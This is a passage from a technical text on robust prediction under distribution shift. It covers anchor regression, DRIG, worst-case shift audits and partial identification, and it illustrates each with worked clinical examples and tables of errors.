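### Comparing past datasets

If two hospitals have supplied data, the designer can test which mechanisms differ between them. The test should compare each variable's distribution given its direct causes, because its overall distribution can differ even when its mechanism is the same.

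Suppose a second clinic has the same prescribing rate within each age group as the clinic with three variables, and the same adverse rate for each combination of age and drug, but half its patients are old instead of 30%. Age is the only target, because only the age mechanism differs between the clinics. The second clinic's larger share of old patients also raises the proportion of patients who get the drug from 38% to 50%, and the overall adverse rate from 0.108 to 0.14. Someone who compared only these overall figures could wrongly conclude that all three mechanisms had changed.

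In the linear model of Shen and colleagues, a noise term with the same distribution in every environment indicates that no intervention has reached its variable, either directly or through a hidden cause. A difference is harder to interpret because either route can produce it. For example, if unrecorded frailty varies between hospitals, the noise changes in every variable that frailty affects, so both dose and severity may look like targets.

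Finding no difference between clinics is weak evidence that none exists when there are few patients. In the clinic with too few nurses, where every adverse rate is 50% higher, the rate for young patients without the drug is 0.075 instead of 0.05. With 200 such patients from each clinic, a test at the 5% level would detect this difference less than one time in five.

### Choosing an anchor

Anchor regression needs no list of targets, but the choice of anchor determines which directions of shift the set contains. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise using a location variable as the anchor if the predictor has to work in new locations, and a batch variable if it has to work in new experimental batches. In one of their examples, the covariate and the outcome are the activities of two genes, and a third, unmeasured gene regulates both. A change of batch may affect any of the three genes, but the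 designer doesn't need to know which, because the batch label can serve as the anchor in every case.

Researchers sometimes use a measured quantity in place of the label. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities and used temperature as the anchor, because pollution in their data tended to be seasonal.

Nothing else in the model may cause the anchor, which rules out some convenient choices. For example, principal components, the weighted combinations of covariates that vary most between patients, violate this condition because the designer computes them from the covariates, as Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) point out in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*.

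### Gamma as a quantile

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give an interpretation of $\gamma$ that requires no causal model. The average squared error among patients with the same anchor value, $\mathbb{E}[R_b^2\mid A]$, varies with the anchor value. If the covariates, outcome and anchor are jointly normal with mean zero, the $\alpha$-quantile of this average equals the anchor regression objective with $\gamma$ set to the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

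This is because, with normal data, the residuals have the same spread around their average at every anchor value, so only the square of that average varies. The average residual $P_AR_b$ is normal with mean zero, so its square is $\mathbb{E}[(P_AR_b)^2]$ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

Suppose the two districts are replaced by a continuous distance from the hospital, with a standard normal distribution and the same effect on delay. Each quantile then corresponds to a value of $\gamma$ and a slope:

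| Quantile of the error across distances | $\gamma$ | Slope on delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.81 |
| 68% | 1.00 (least squares) | 1.67 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.43 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 1.34 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 1.23 |

With the slope of 1.34, the average squared error is at most 4.32 for 95% of distances, compared with 4.93 for least squares.

A designer may find "95% of distances" easier to choose than a multiple of past shifts, but the percentage refers to distances in the training data. It does not cover a region where most patients live further away than those distances. It also applies to the average error at each distance, so individual patients can have much larger errors.

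### Validation on past environments

Bühlmann and Ćevid also suggest letting past environments choose $\gamma$:

1. Leave out one environment and fit a predictor to the others for each candidate $\gamma$.
2. Measure each predictor's error in the omitted environment.
3. Repeat this for every environment, and choose the $\gamma$ whose largest error is smallest.

Oberst and colleagues used a version that minimises the average error instead of the largest. They tested on each of the four seasons separately in each of the five cities, which made 20 cases. In each case, they chose $\gamma$ from values between 1 and 41 by leaving out each of the other three seasons in turn. This gave 41 in nine cases and 1, which is least squares, in the other eleven. When it gave 41, the amount of protection therefore depended on the upper limit the researchers had set.

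This kind of validation measures protection only against shifts that have already happened. If the average delay in every past hospital was within 1 unit of the overall average, the best slope for the most extreme of them is 1.67, which is also the least-squares slope. If patients at the next hospital arrive 3 units late, that slope has an error of 7.22, while a slope of 1.18 has an error of 4.64.

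Future shifts can be larger than any seen in past environments, even if the process that generates the shifts never changes. Suppose the hospitals' shifts are independent draws from one continuous distribution. After four hospitals, the chance that the next one has a larger shift than all four is 1/5, and the chance that at least one of the next ten does is 10/14, or 71%. The risk is greater if the process does change, for example because the predictor is sold in another country.

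The exact value of $\gamma$ may not matter much. In single-cell gene-activity data, Shen and colleagues found that the largest error across 50 test environments was fairly stable once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5. However, they had selected those 50 because least squares on the reference data did worst there, and the choice of $\gamma$ could still be crucial for some interventions. When no data from the test distribution are available, they leave the choice to domain expertise.

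### Using data from the new site

In Shen and colleagues' intensive-care example, the new hospital knows a patient's covariates on arrival but has to wait 48 hours for the outcome, heart rate. So at first it has many records but few with outcomes.

Their method DRIG-A uses both kinds of record to set the strength and the environment weights. Let $G^e$ be the matrix of mean squares and mean products of the recorded variables in environment $e$. DRIG gives the same coefficients as least squares in a population with the matrix

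$$J=G^0+\sum_e w_e\,(G^e-G^0),\qquad w_e=\gamma\,\omega^e.$$

DRIG-A chooses the non-negative numbers $w_e$ that bring $J$ closest to the new site's matrix. Their sum is $\gamma$. It estimates that matrix's covariate entries from the records without outcomes, and the entries involving the outcome from the labelled cases. Each part has more influence the more records it is estimated from. The method also works without labelled cases.

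In the DRIG example with one covariate, the mean square of $X$ was 1 in the reference environment and 2.25 in the second. Suppose it is 4 in a new hospital that has no outcomes yet. Solving $1+1.25w=4$ gives $w=2.4$, so $\gamma=4.8$ if the two training environments have equal weight. The resulting slope is 2.125, and no linear predictor does better if the new hospital differs only by a larger independent shift in $X$. But if the outcome's noise has also changed, or has become more strongly correlated with $X$, the slope may be wrong even though the match on $X$ is just as close, and labelled cases are needed to detect this.

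DRIG-A can be too rigid when there are few environments. With ten covariates, the part of the matrix for the covariates alone has 55 distinct entries, and two training environments leave only one number to adjust. DRIG-A+ therefore introduces a matrix $\Gamma_x$, which rescales and mixes the covariates, and a number $\gamma_y$, which rescales the outcome. Its penalty is the average excess, over the environment where it is smallest, of

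$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma_yY^e-b^\top\Gamma_xX^e)^2\big].$$

The records without outcomes determine $\Gamma_x$, so the few labelled cases are needed only for $\gamma_y$. Shen and colleagues prove that this predictor has a lower expected error than least squares fitted to the new site's own records if there are enough unlabelled records, the labelled ones are sufficiently few, and the outcome's products with the covariates vary enough. The advantage disappears as labelled cases accumulate.

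This flexibility can also move the predictor away from the causal one. In the one-covariate example, suppose $\Gamma_x$ doubles $X$ and $\gamma_y$ leaves $Y$ unchanged. The penalty is $0.625(2-2b)^2$, which is zero at a slope of 1 instead of the causal slope of 2. The set protects against hospitals where each shift in $X$ comes with an equal and opposite direct shift in $Y$. This is useful if the new site behaves this way, but harmful if the mismatch comes from an inaccurate estimate based on a few labelled cases.

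### Noisy measurements of the anchor

Suppose the records don't contain the patient's true distance $A$, only a clerk's rough estimate, $W=A+\varepsilon_W$, whose error is independent of everything else. Oberst and colleagues worked out what happens when the designer uses $W$ as the anchor. Let $A$ have variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variance of $W$ that comes from $A$. Regressing the residual on $W$ explains only a share $\rho$ of what $A$ would have explained, so the penalty is too small. The set then protects against a new anchor value $\nu$ only if

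$$\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]\le1+(\gamma-1)\rho,$$

whereas with the true distance the limit would be $\gamma$. If half the variance of $W$ is noise, choosing $\gamma=5$ gives protection only up to a mean square of 3, and the slope on delay is 1.40 instead of 1.29.

A designer who knew that $\rho$ was 0.5 could restore the limit of 5 by raising $\gamma$ to 9. But in general, the data on covariates, outcome and $W$ don't determine $\rho$. With $\gamma=9$, the limit would be 3 if $\rho$ were 0.25, and 7.4 if it were 0.8. With several anchors, the noise can also change the shape of the set, and then no single $\gamma$ restores it.

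When some anchors are measured with more noise than others, a predictor can rely on the wrong covariates. Oberst and colleagues simulated one anchor that moved the causes of the outcome and another that moved its effects, and measured the second less accurately. The effects then appeared less sensitive to shifts than they were, so the predictor relied on them more. In the infection example, poor records of which machine produced each reading could make the marker appear stable in the same way.

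A second measurement $Z=A+\varepsilon_Z$, with an error independent of the first, solves the problem. For one anchor, the method replaces the anchor-explained part of the squared residual with

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_bW]\,\mathbb{E}[ZR_b]}{\mathbb{E}[ZW]}.$$

If the residual is $cA$ plus independent noise, each factor in the numerator equals $c$ and the denominator equals the variance of $A$, which is 1, because the measurement errors average out of the products. The result is $c^2$, the same as with the true distance. Oberst and colleagues prove the general version for linear models, where the protected set is again the one for the exact anchor.

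This works only if each measurement has as many components as there are anchors and responds to every direction in which the anchors vary. If one clerk estimates distance and another estimates frailty, neither estimate helps correct the other. The errors must also be independent. If both clerks use the same outdated map and their errors have a covariance of 0.5, the denominator rises to 1.5 and the extra penalty is a third too small.

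Under mild conditions, one noisy measurement is enough to protect against shifts of unlimited size, because a residual uncorrelated with $W$ is then also uncorrelated with $A$. The second measurement also helps little when there is little noise. Using the pollution data, Oberst and colleagues made two copies of temperature in which noise accounted for a tenth of the variance. Using both copies gave the same average error as using one.

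### Centring the set on an expected shift

The sets for anchor regression are centred on the training average, so protection against later arrivals comes with equal protection against earlier ones. A designer who already knows that the new hospital is remote doesn't need both. In targeted anchor regression, Oberst and colleagues let the designer specify an expected anchor value $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ for the variation around it. The set contains every $\nu$ with

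$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu-\mu)(\nu-\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\Sigma,$$

and the predictor gets an intercept as well as slopes. The same predictor also minimises the ordinary expected error if the anchor's mean is $\mu$ and its covariance is $\Sigma$. Because $\Sigma$ need not match the variation in training, the designer can allow for large changes in one direction and small ones in another.

Suppose the new hospital's patients live 3 units further away on average, and the variance of distance is still 1. Least squares attributes part of their longer delay to frailty, so it overestimates severity by 2 units on average. The targeted predictor keeps the slope of 1.67 and subtracts 2. An ordinary anchor set needs $\gamma=10$ to include this hospital. The table gives expected squared errors.

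| Predictor | If the expected shift occurs | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 7.67 | 3.67 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=10$ | 4.67 | 4.42 |
| Targeted anchor regression | 3.67 | 7.67 |

Targeting removes all of the extra error if the forecast of the direction is right, but if the forecast is wrong, it does as badly as least squares would have. Anchor regression is a compromise that doesn't require forecasting the direction.

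In the nine pollution cases where validation had selected extra protection, the mean squared error was 0.537 for least squares, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the targeted version. The targeted version used the test season's actual mean and variance of temperature, which a designer would normally have to forecast. Another predictor added temperature to the regression and then used the season's mean temperature for every hour. Its error was 0.569, worse than ignoring temperature.

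### Protecting against the wrong shift

A larger set can make the predictor worse if the designer has misjudged the direction of the shift. In the example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues where the hidden confounder shifts, even the true direct effect predicts worse than least squares. The same happens in the first two-district example, where the training districts differ only in distance and the model is $X:=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y:=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$.

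Suppose that the new hospital is at an average distance but its patients are frailer by $t$, so that $H:=\varepsilon_H+t$ and $A$ is 0. The expected squared error of the slope $b$ is

$$(3-b)^2(1+t^2)+(1-b)^2+1.$$

This is $5+4t^2$ for the true effect ($b=1$) and $(29+16t^2)/9$ for least squares ($b=5/3$). The least-squares value is smaller for every $t$. The next table compares shifts of equal size, $t^2=5$, in frailty and in delay.

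| Predictor | Slope | Delay shifts | Frailty shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 2.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Least squares | 1.67 | 5.44 | 12.11 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.43 | 18.71 |
| True direct effect | 1.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

When frailty shifts, each increase in $\gamma$ makes the error larger. Frail patients arrive late, so a steep slope on delay partly makes up for frailty not being recorded. Anchor regression flattens the slope because the training districts differed only in distance, and delay caused by distance doesn't indicate frailty.

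### Plausibility is a judgement

All these methods require somebody to decide what is plausible, and the shift that occurs may be one that nobody considered. Causal models do not remove this difficulty. Thams (2022), in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, says it is "only an assumption" that causal effects are stable across settings, though he finds it appealing to believe that they are more stable than confounding.

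The designer can run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates the worst-case risk of several predictors over several sets. In the last table, the choice between distance and frailty matters more than the choice between $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=5$. A designer who doesn't know which shift to expect can minimise the larger of the two errors, which gives a slope of 2 and an error of 8 under either shift. That error is nearly twice the 4.43 that anchor regression achieves when only delays shift, so it would be worth some effort to learn which change to expect.

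A sensitivity analysis cannot determine how likely each set is, so it can't show whether the extra protection is worthwhile. Like a single set, it also depends on which changes the same people can think of. Adding a distance ball to the list of sets includes changes that nobody has named, but the worst of them may be impossible.

Some shifts would not affect the choice of predictor even if the designer anticipated them. For example, a drug-resistant strain adds the same amount to a predictor's error whatever slope it uses for delay, so the hospital would have to record some outcomes before it could correct the predictions.

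## How can the worst plausible shift for an existing model be found?

A sensitivity analysis needs the worst-case risk of each predictor it compares, and some of these may be models that someone else has already trained. For a linear predictor in the anchor model, the anchor regression objective gives this risk. Thams and colleagues developed a method that works for any model. It needs only the model's loss on each record in a sample from the training distribution, so an auditor can use it without access to the model. It returns the most damaging shift it can find and the estimated loss under that shift.

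### Adding a parameter to a mechanism

The designer first writes the mechanism of each intervention target in exponential-family form. For a target $W$ with direct causes $Z$, this is

$$p(w\mid z)=g(w)\exp\big\{\varphi(z)^\top T(w)-h(\varphi(z))\big\}.$$

Here $T(w)$ is a summary of $w$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the parameter that determines which values of $w$ are common for patients with causes $z$. The functions $g$ and $h$ complete the formula so that the probabilities add up to one. Every distribution of a yes-or-no variable has this form, with $T(w)=w$ and $\varphi(z)$ equal to the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Normal and Poisson distributions also have this form, but some continuous distributions do not. The parameter may depend on the causes in any way.

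A shift replaces $\varphi(z)$ with $\varphi(z)+s(z;\delta)$, where the designer chooses the function $s$ and $s(z;0)=0$. The uncertainty set contains one distribution for every $\delta$ within a bound such as $\|\delta\|\le\lambda$. Thams and colleagues call this a parametric robustness set. In the three-variable clinic example, 30% of patients are old, a log-odds of $-0.847$. Adding 0.847 raises the log-odds to 0 and the proportion of old patients to 50%.

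The log-odds scale makes shifts in rare and common events easier to compare. Thams and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both would make the rare event a thousand times as likely, whereas the log-odds shift that takes 0.6 to 0.7 raises 0.0001 only to about 0.00016. Few doctors think in log-odds, but if the same $\delta$ applies to every patient, they can specify a change in the overall rate instead, because each attainable rate corresponds to exactly one $\delta$. For example, a manager can say that testing might fall from 20% to 15%, and a computer can calculate the corresponding $\delta$.

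### Why reweighting becomes unreliable

Importance weighting is the obvious way to calculate the loss after a shift. It gives each record the weight $p_\delta(w\mid z)/p(w\mid z)$, and the weighted average of the losses estimates the shifted risk. In the clinic, old patients get a weight of 5/3 and young ones 5/7, which gives the correct adverse rate of 0.14.

With continuous variables, the weights can vary too much to give a reliable estimate. Suppose the marker machine's noise is normal with variance 1, and the readings drift upwards by $m$ units. The variance of the weights is $e^{m^2}-1$, which is 1.7 for a drift of 1 unit and about $4\times10^{15}$ for a drift of 6. With a drift of 6, a few records with unusually high readings would dominate the estimate, and most samples would have no records high enough to represent the shifted readings. The weights for several targets also multiply,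 so moderate shifts in many variables can have the same effect.

The weighted loss can have several peaks, so an optimiser searching for the worst $\delta$ may stop at one that isn't the highest. It also tends to select a $\delta$ for which a few high-loss records happen to have large weights, which makes the estimated loss too high.

### The second-order approximation

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near the training distribution. Write $L(\delta)$ for the model's expected loss after a shift. Then

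$$L(\delta)\approx L(0)+\delta^\top G+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $G$ contains the slopes of the risk at $\delta=0$ and $H$ its curvature. For a single target with a one-dimensional summary $T$ and $s(z;\delta)=\delta$, they prove that

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,T(W)\mid Z)\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,\,(T(W)-\mathbb{E}[T(W)\mid Z])^2\mid Z\big)\big].$$

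The formula for $G$ holds because, as $\delta$ moves away from zero, a record's weight changes at the rate $T(W)-\mathbb{E}[T(W)\mid Z]$. Averaging this rate times the loss gives the covariance. Both quantities are averages over the training distribution, so the auditor can estimate them without weights:

1. Calculate the model's loss on each validation record.
2. Predict the loss from $Z$, and predict $T(W)$ from $Z$, using any regression method.
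3. Subtract the predictions to get two residuals for each record.
4. Average the product of the two residuals to get $G$, and the product of the loss residual with the square of the other to get $H$.

In the clinic, the average loss is 0.22 for old patients and 0.06 for young ones, and age has no causes in the model. With $\delta$ acting on the log-odds of being old,

$$G=0.3\times0.7\times(0.22-0.06)=0.0336,\qquad H=0.0336\times(0.7^2-0.3^2)=0.01344.$$

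For the shift that makes half the patients old, the approximation gives

$$0.108+0.0336(0.847)+\tfrac12(0.01344)(0.847)^2\approx0.141,$$

compared with the exact 0.140. It gets worse further out. At $\delta=3$ the exact rate is 0.203, but the approximation gives 0.269, although no mix of ages can raise the rate above 0.22.

For a shift of this simple kind, Thams and colleagues prove that the error is at most

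$$\tfrac12\,\delta^2\sup_{0\le t\le1}\big|H_{t\delta}-H\big|,$$

where $H_{t\delta}$ is the same covariance in the distribution shifted by $t\delta$. On the way from 30% to 50% old patients, the curvature falls from 0.01344 to 0, so the bound is 0.0048. The actual error is 0.0013. Calculating the bound requires knowing the curvature in the shifted distributions, which an auditor usually doesn't. It is more useful as a guide to when the approximation works, which is when the loss responds to each further step much as it did to the first.

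In linear models with squared error, the approximation is exact for shifts in the mean of a normal variable. For the regression on all five covariates in the infection example, it gives a loss of $1/3+m^2/9$ for any drift $m$ of the marker machine, including the 6 units that made the weights useless. This exactness depends on the relation staying linear beyond the recorded readings. With a neural network, the curvature near today's readings may be a poor guide to the loss 6 units higher.

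### Searching within the bound

The worst shift is now the $\delta$ that maximises a quadratic function subject to $\|\delta\|\le\lambda$. This is the trust-region problem, which specialised algorithms solve in polynomial time even if the function curves upwards in some directions. The designer can replace the bound with any single quadratic constraint, such as one that allows larger shifts in some directions than in others.

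Suppose prescribing in the clinic may change as well as age, with a separate log-odds shift in prescribing for each age group. The slopes are 0.0336 for age, 0.0056 for prescribing to the young and $-0.0048$ for prescribing to the old, whom the drug helps. If the vector of three shifts may have a length of up to 0.847, the approximate worst case is $(0.83,\,0.08,\,-0.15)$. Under this shift, 49.6% of patients are old, 21% of the young and 78% of the old get the drug, and the adverse rate is 0.141. Nearly all of the shift is in age, so the auditor learns that this predictor is much more sensitive to the age of the patients than to prescribing.

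### Tests on laboratory orders and generated faces

Thams and colleagues first simulated a hospital where half the patients are sick and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A model predicts disease from whether a doctor ordered the test and from any test result. The researchers shifted the log-odds of testing by the same amount for every patient, up to 2 in either direction. The approximation identified the true worst shift in that range. Reducing testing worsened the model's performance more than increasing it did, and a small increase slightly improved performance.

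The larger experiment used a network that classifies gender from photographs of faces. A generator trained on CelebA produced the images from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, so the researchers could generate new images under any shift and measure the true accuracy. The shift had 31 components, one for each attribute and combination of its causes. The researchers searched for the worst shift on each of 100 validation sets of 1,000 images, both with the approximation and by maximising the reweighted loss.

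The table gives average accuracies. Before any shift, accuracy was 91.2%.

| Bound $\lambda$ | Approximation's worst shift: true accuracy | Its estimate by approximation | Its estimate by reweighting | Reweighting's worst shift: true accuracy | Its estimate by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

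At $\lambda=2$, the approximation found a more damaging shift than reweighting in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds rather than 2.14. At $\lambda=10$, reweighting found more damaging shifts but gave far too pessimistic estimates of their effect. Its estimates were reliable for a shift that the approximation had chosen. These results favour searching with the approximation and then estimating the loss by reweighting, at least for yes-or-no attributes.

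In a typical run at $\lambda=2$, the shift raised baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%, lowered it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4%, and lowered lipstick use among young women from 92.4% to 86.8%. The classifier was less accurate under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. It had apparently learned to use baldness and lipstick as signs of gender.

The generator stayed fixed, so the relationship between attributes and images could not change. With real photographs, a new camera could change it, and Thams and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly cover this. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) addresses such changes with causal generative models that alter the scanner type or recorded sex in a medical image while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. On chest X-rays and mammograms, tests on these altered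 images predicted performance on real shifted data better than tests with classical perturbations did. The tester has to specify the shift, and the result depends on how accurately the generator reproduces the effect of a different scanner.

### The worst subpopulation

The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, applied earlier to a diagnostic model's worst 60% of patients, doesn't require a formula for the shift. The auditor chooses variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay fixed, variables $W$ whose distribution given $Z$ may change, and a share $\alpha$ of the population. The method then searches for the subpopulation of that share with the highest average loss. It selects only on $W$ and $Z$ and takes the same share at every value of $Z$.

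Let $\mu(w,z)$ be the average loss among records with those values. The worst-case risk is given by the formula used in RISe, with a separate threshold $\eta(z)$ for each value of the fixed variables:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(Z)+\frac1\alpha\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+\Big].$$

With many variables, machine-learning estimates of $\mu$ and $\eta$ converge slowly, and inserting them into the formula would bias the answer. The method therefore estimates both functions on one part of the data and applies them to another. For each record in the estimated worst subpopulation, it adds the gap between actual and predicted loss, divided by $\alpha$. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, with this correction and $N$ records, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, provided the errors in $\mu$ and $\eta$ shrink faster than $N^{-1/3}$. The confidence intervals widen as $\alpha$ falls. A heavily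 smoothed estimate of $\mu$ can also average out a small group's high losses, so that the method underestimates the worst-case loss.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses a similar correction and gives an upper confidence bound even when a large neural network estimates the conditional loss.

### A check against a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied their method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, trained on records from a hospital with 278,947 emergency visits. They fixed the distribution of demographics and disease, let decisions to order a laboratory test vary, and estimated worst-case accuracy from 10,000 held-out patients. A second hospital had similar patients but tested 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with a testing rate of 23% had $\alpha=0.39$. The model's actual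 accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subpopulation and within its 95% confidence interval.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the researchers used the second hospital's testing rate to choose the point of comparison. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

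### How the two methods differ

| | Parametric set | Worst subpopulation |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor chooses | Targets, form of the shift, bound on $\delta$ | Fixed and changing variables, share $\alpha$ |
| Main assumption | Exponential-family form for the changing mechanisms | Accurate estimates of the average loss |
| Result | New probabilities for each mechanism | A selection of records that somebody must then describe |
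| Main danger | The real change has another form | The worst selection matches no real policy |

The earlier caveat about confounding applies to both methods.

In the clinic example, the form of the uncertainty set affects how cautious it is. If only prescribing may change, the worst 60% within each age group has the adverse rate of 0.117 found earlier. In that subpopulation, the proportion on the drug rises from 20% to 33% among the young and falls from 80% to 67% among the old. These are log-odds shifts of 0.693 in opposite directions, so a parametric set that allows each group its own shift of up to 0.693 has the same worst case. If both groups must have the same shift, the worst rate is only 0.110, barely above the 0.108 in training. The set with a shared shift better describes a hospital where the drug becomes cheaper for everyone, while the set with separate shifts better describes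 one where doctors revise their view of who benefits.

In the simulated laboratory, any share below 27% allows the absurd testing policy described earlier. Thams and colleagues still regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Using the worst shift in an audit

The worst shift is something that a doctor can judge. Thams and colleagues suggest showing experts both the shift and the resulting loss, tightening the set if the shift is unrealistic, and repeating the search. In the simulated laboratory, where the model's accuracy was 75%, this took three rounds:

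| Permitted changes in testing | Worst accuracy | What the worst hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 16% | Tests all the healthy and none of the sick |
| Limited difference between sick and healthy | 50% | Tests nobody |
| Same log-odds shift for all, overall rate falls by at most 20 points | 69% | Tests fewer patients of both kinds |

Each round raises the reported accuracy, so an auditor who wants a good result may be tempted to run too many rounds. The experts can help prevent this by judging whether a shift is realistic before they see the loss.

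The auditor can also compare models. In another version of the laboratory example, a model that used only age had the same loss under every testing policy, but the model that used all the features had a lower worst-case loss for log-odds shifts of up to 1.5. For sepsis, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the ordinary model with one trained by graph surgery, testing each on its own worst subpopulations. The surgery model did better, and the difference was significant for shares of 10% or less. The ordinary model still outperformed qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use, on every worst subpopulation they examined.

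If a damaging shift is realistic, users can be warned about it. In the subpopulations where the sepsis model performed worst, test orders were less strongly correlated with disease. The model is therefore likely to do worse in hospitals that test widely rather than selectively, although doubling the testing rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

Sometimes the auditor knows in advance which association is suspect. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) tests whether classifiers built on physiological foundation models rely on where a record came from (its provenance). It reweights held-out records so that the association between provenance and diagnosis stays, disappears or reverses, without changing the overall frequency of each provenance or diagnosis. It then compares the classifier's loss of performance with that of a control classifier. Like other reweighting methods, it cannot test a combination of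 diagnosis and provenance that never occurs in the data.

Once the model is in use, the auditor can watch for the shifts that the search identified, but a change in the records may not reflect a change in the patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates population changes from faults in the software that prepares the data. Suppose the clinic's records start to show 50% old patients. The adverse rate rises to 0.14 if the patients really are older, but stays at 0.108 if a fault has labelled some young patients as old. In the second case, the right response is to repair the software. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources of change generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the benefit of a repair.

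### Why a small worst case is not a certificate

A low worst-case loss applies only to shifts that fit the auditor's choice of mechanisms, form and bound. Thams and colleagues warn that it can be misleadingly optimistic if the set omits an important real change. They add that a model with a small worst-case error can still be objectionable, for example because it implicitly relies on a patient's race. The loss is also an average over patients, so it can stay low even if the model does much worse on a small group.

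Analysts who start from a tolerable loss don't have to fix the bound in advance. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, calculate the smallest perturbation of the data that raises the risk to a chosen level. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive, because engineers can more easily say how much error they would accept than how large a set should be. Blanchet and colleagues measure the perturbation with a transport distance instead of by mechanism, but the same question can be asked of a causal set. For the clinic's adverse rate to reach 0.15 through a change in age alone, the odds of a patient being old would have to triple, making 56% of patients old.

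The outcome's own mechanism needs a separate check, since both analyses of the clinic held it fixed. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) multiplies the outcome's density given the covariates by $e^{\eta q(y)}$ and rescales it, where $q$ is an increasing function and $\eta$ is now the size of the change. For a yes-or-no outcome with $q(y)=y$, this adds $\eta$ to the log-odds, as a parametric shift would. Data from a new site without outcomes cannot determine $\eta$, so the analyst tries a range of values. In the clinic, raising the odds of an adverse outcome by half for every kind of patient also brings the overall rate to 0.15. Auditing only age and prescribing would miss this shift, which is 0.41 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.10 for age.

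## What can be promised for changes the training data never show?

An auditor can calculate a worst case only if the data and the causal graph determine the loss after each permitted shift. With a hidden confounder, they often don't. Several causal models may then fit the same data but imply different worst-case risks, a situation called partial identification. A designer can still look for the best guarantee that holds in all of these models.

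### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose a hospital records the delay $X$ before admission and the severity $Y$ of the infection, but not the patient's frailty $H$:

$$X:=H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y:=\beta X+cH+\varepsilon_Y.$$

All the terms are normal with mean zero, $H$ and the noise terms are independent, and $H$ and $\varepsilon_X$ have variance 1. Here are two versions of this model:

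| Model | Effect of delay $\beta$ | Effect of frailty $c$ | Variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild confounding | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Strong confounding | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The least-squares slope is $\beta+c/2$, which is 1.5 in both models. The residual variance is $c^2/2$ plus the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$, which is 3 in both. Since the data are normal, the two models give the same distribution of delay and severity, so we can't distinguish them however many records we collect from this hospital.

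At a new hospital, patients arrive 2 units later, or perhaps 2 units earlier. The expected squared error of the prediction $bX$ is then

$$3+2(b-1.5)^2+4(b-\beta)^2.$$

The first two terms are the training error, which is the same in both models. The last term is the effect of the shift, and it depends on $\beta$.

| Slope $b$ | Error under mild confounding | Error under strong confounding |
|---|---|---|
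| 1.50 (least squares) | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 1.17 (best if confounding is mild) | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 1.00 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.83 (best if confounding is strong) | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The slope 5/6 has a worst error of 4.33 over the two models. No slope can have a better guarantee, because 4.33 is the smallest error possible under strong confounding. Using this slope raises the training error from 3 to 3.89. Adding an intercept would not help, because the shift may go in either direction.

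This guarantee depends on having only two candidates. With the variances of $H$ and $\varepsilon_X$ still fixed at 1, any $\beta$ between 0.28 and 2.72 fits the records for some choice of $c$ and outcome noise. Over that range the best slope is 1.5, the least-squares slope, and the best guarantee is 9. If the variances are unknown too, every $\beta$ fits and there is no finite guarantee. The designer then has to exclude some models on other grounds or collect different data. At a hospital where patients arrive 2 units later, average severity would be 2 higher under mild confounding and 1 higher under strong confounding, so a fairly small sample from there could tell the two apart.

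### Seen and unseen directions

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the best guarantee for linear models with any number of covariates. Their model allows hidden confounding, and environments can add shifts to the covariates but not to the outcome or the confounder. One training environment is an unshifted reference.

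Kostin and colleagues divide the possible shifts into seen directions, in which the training environments differed, and unseen ones. The data determine the outcome's causal coefficients only along the seen directions. If future shifts stay within those directions, the worst-case risk is known even when some causal coefficients are not, which is why anchor regression can calculate its guarantee. Unseen directions require an outside assumption, so Kostin and colleagues assume that the vector of causal coefficients has length at most $C$. Once the data have fixed the seen part $\beta_S$, the rest can have length at most $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta_S\|^2}$.

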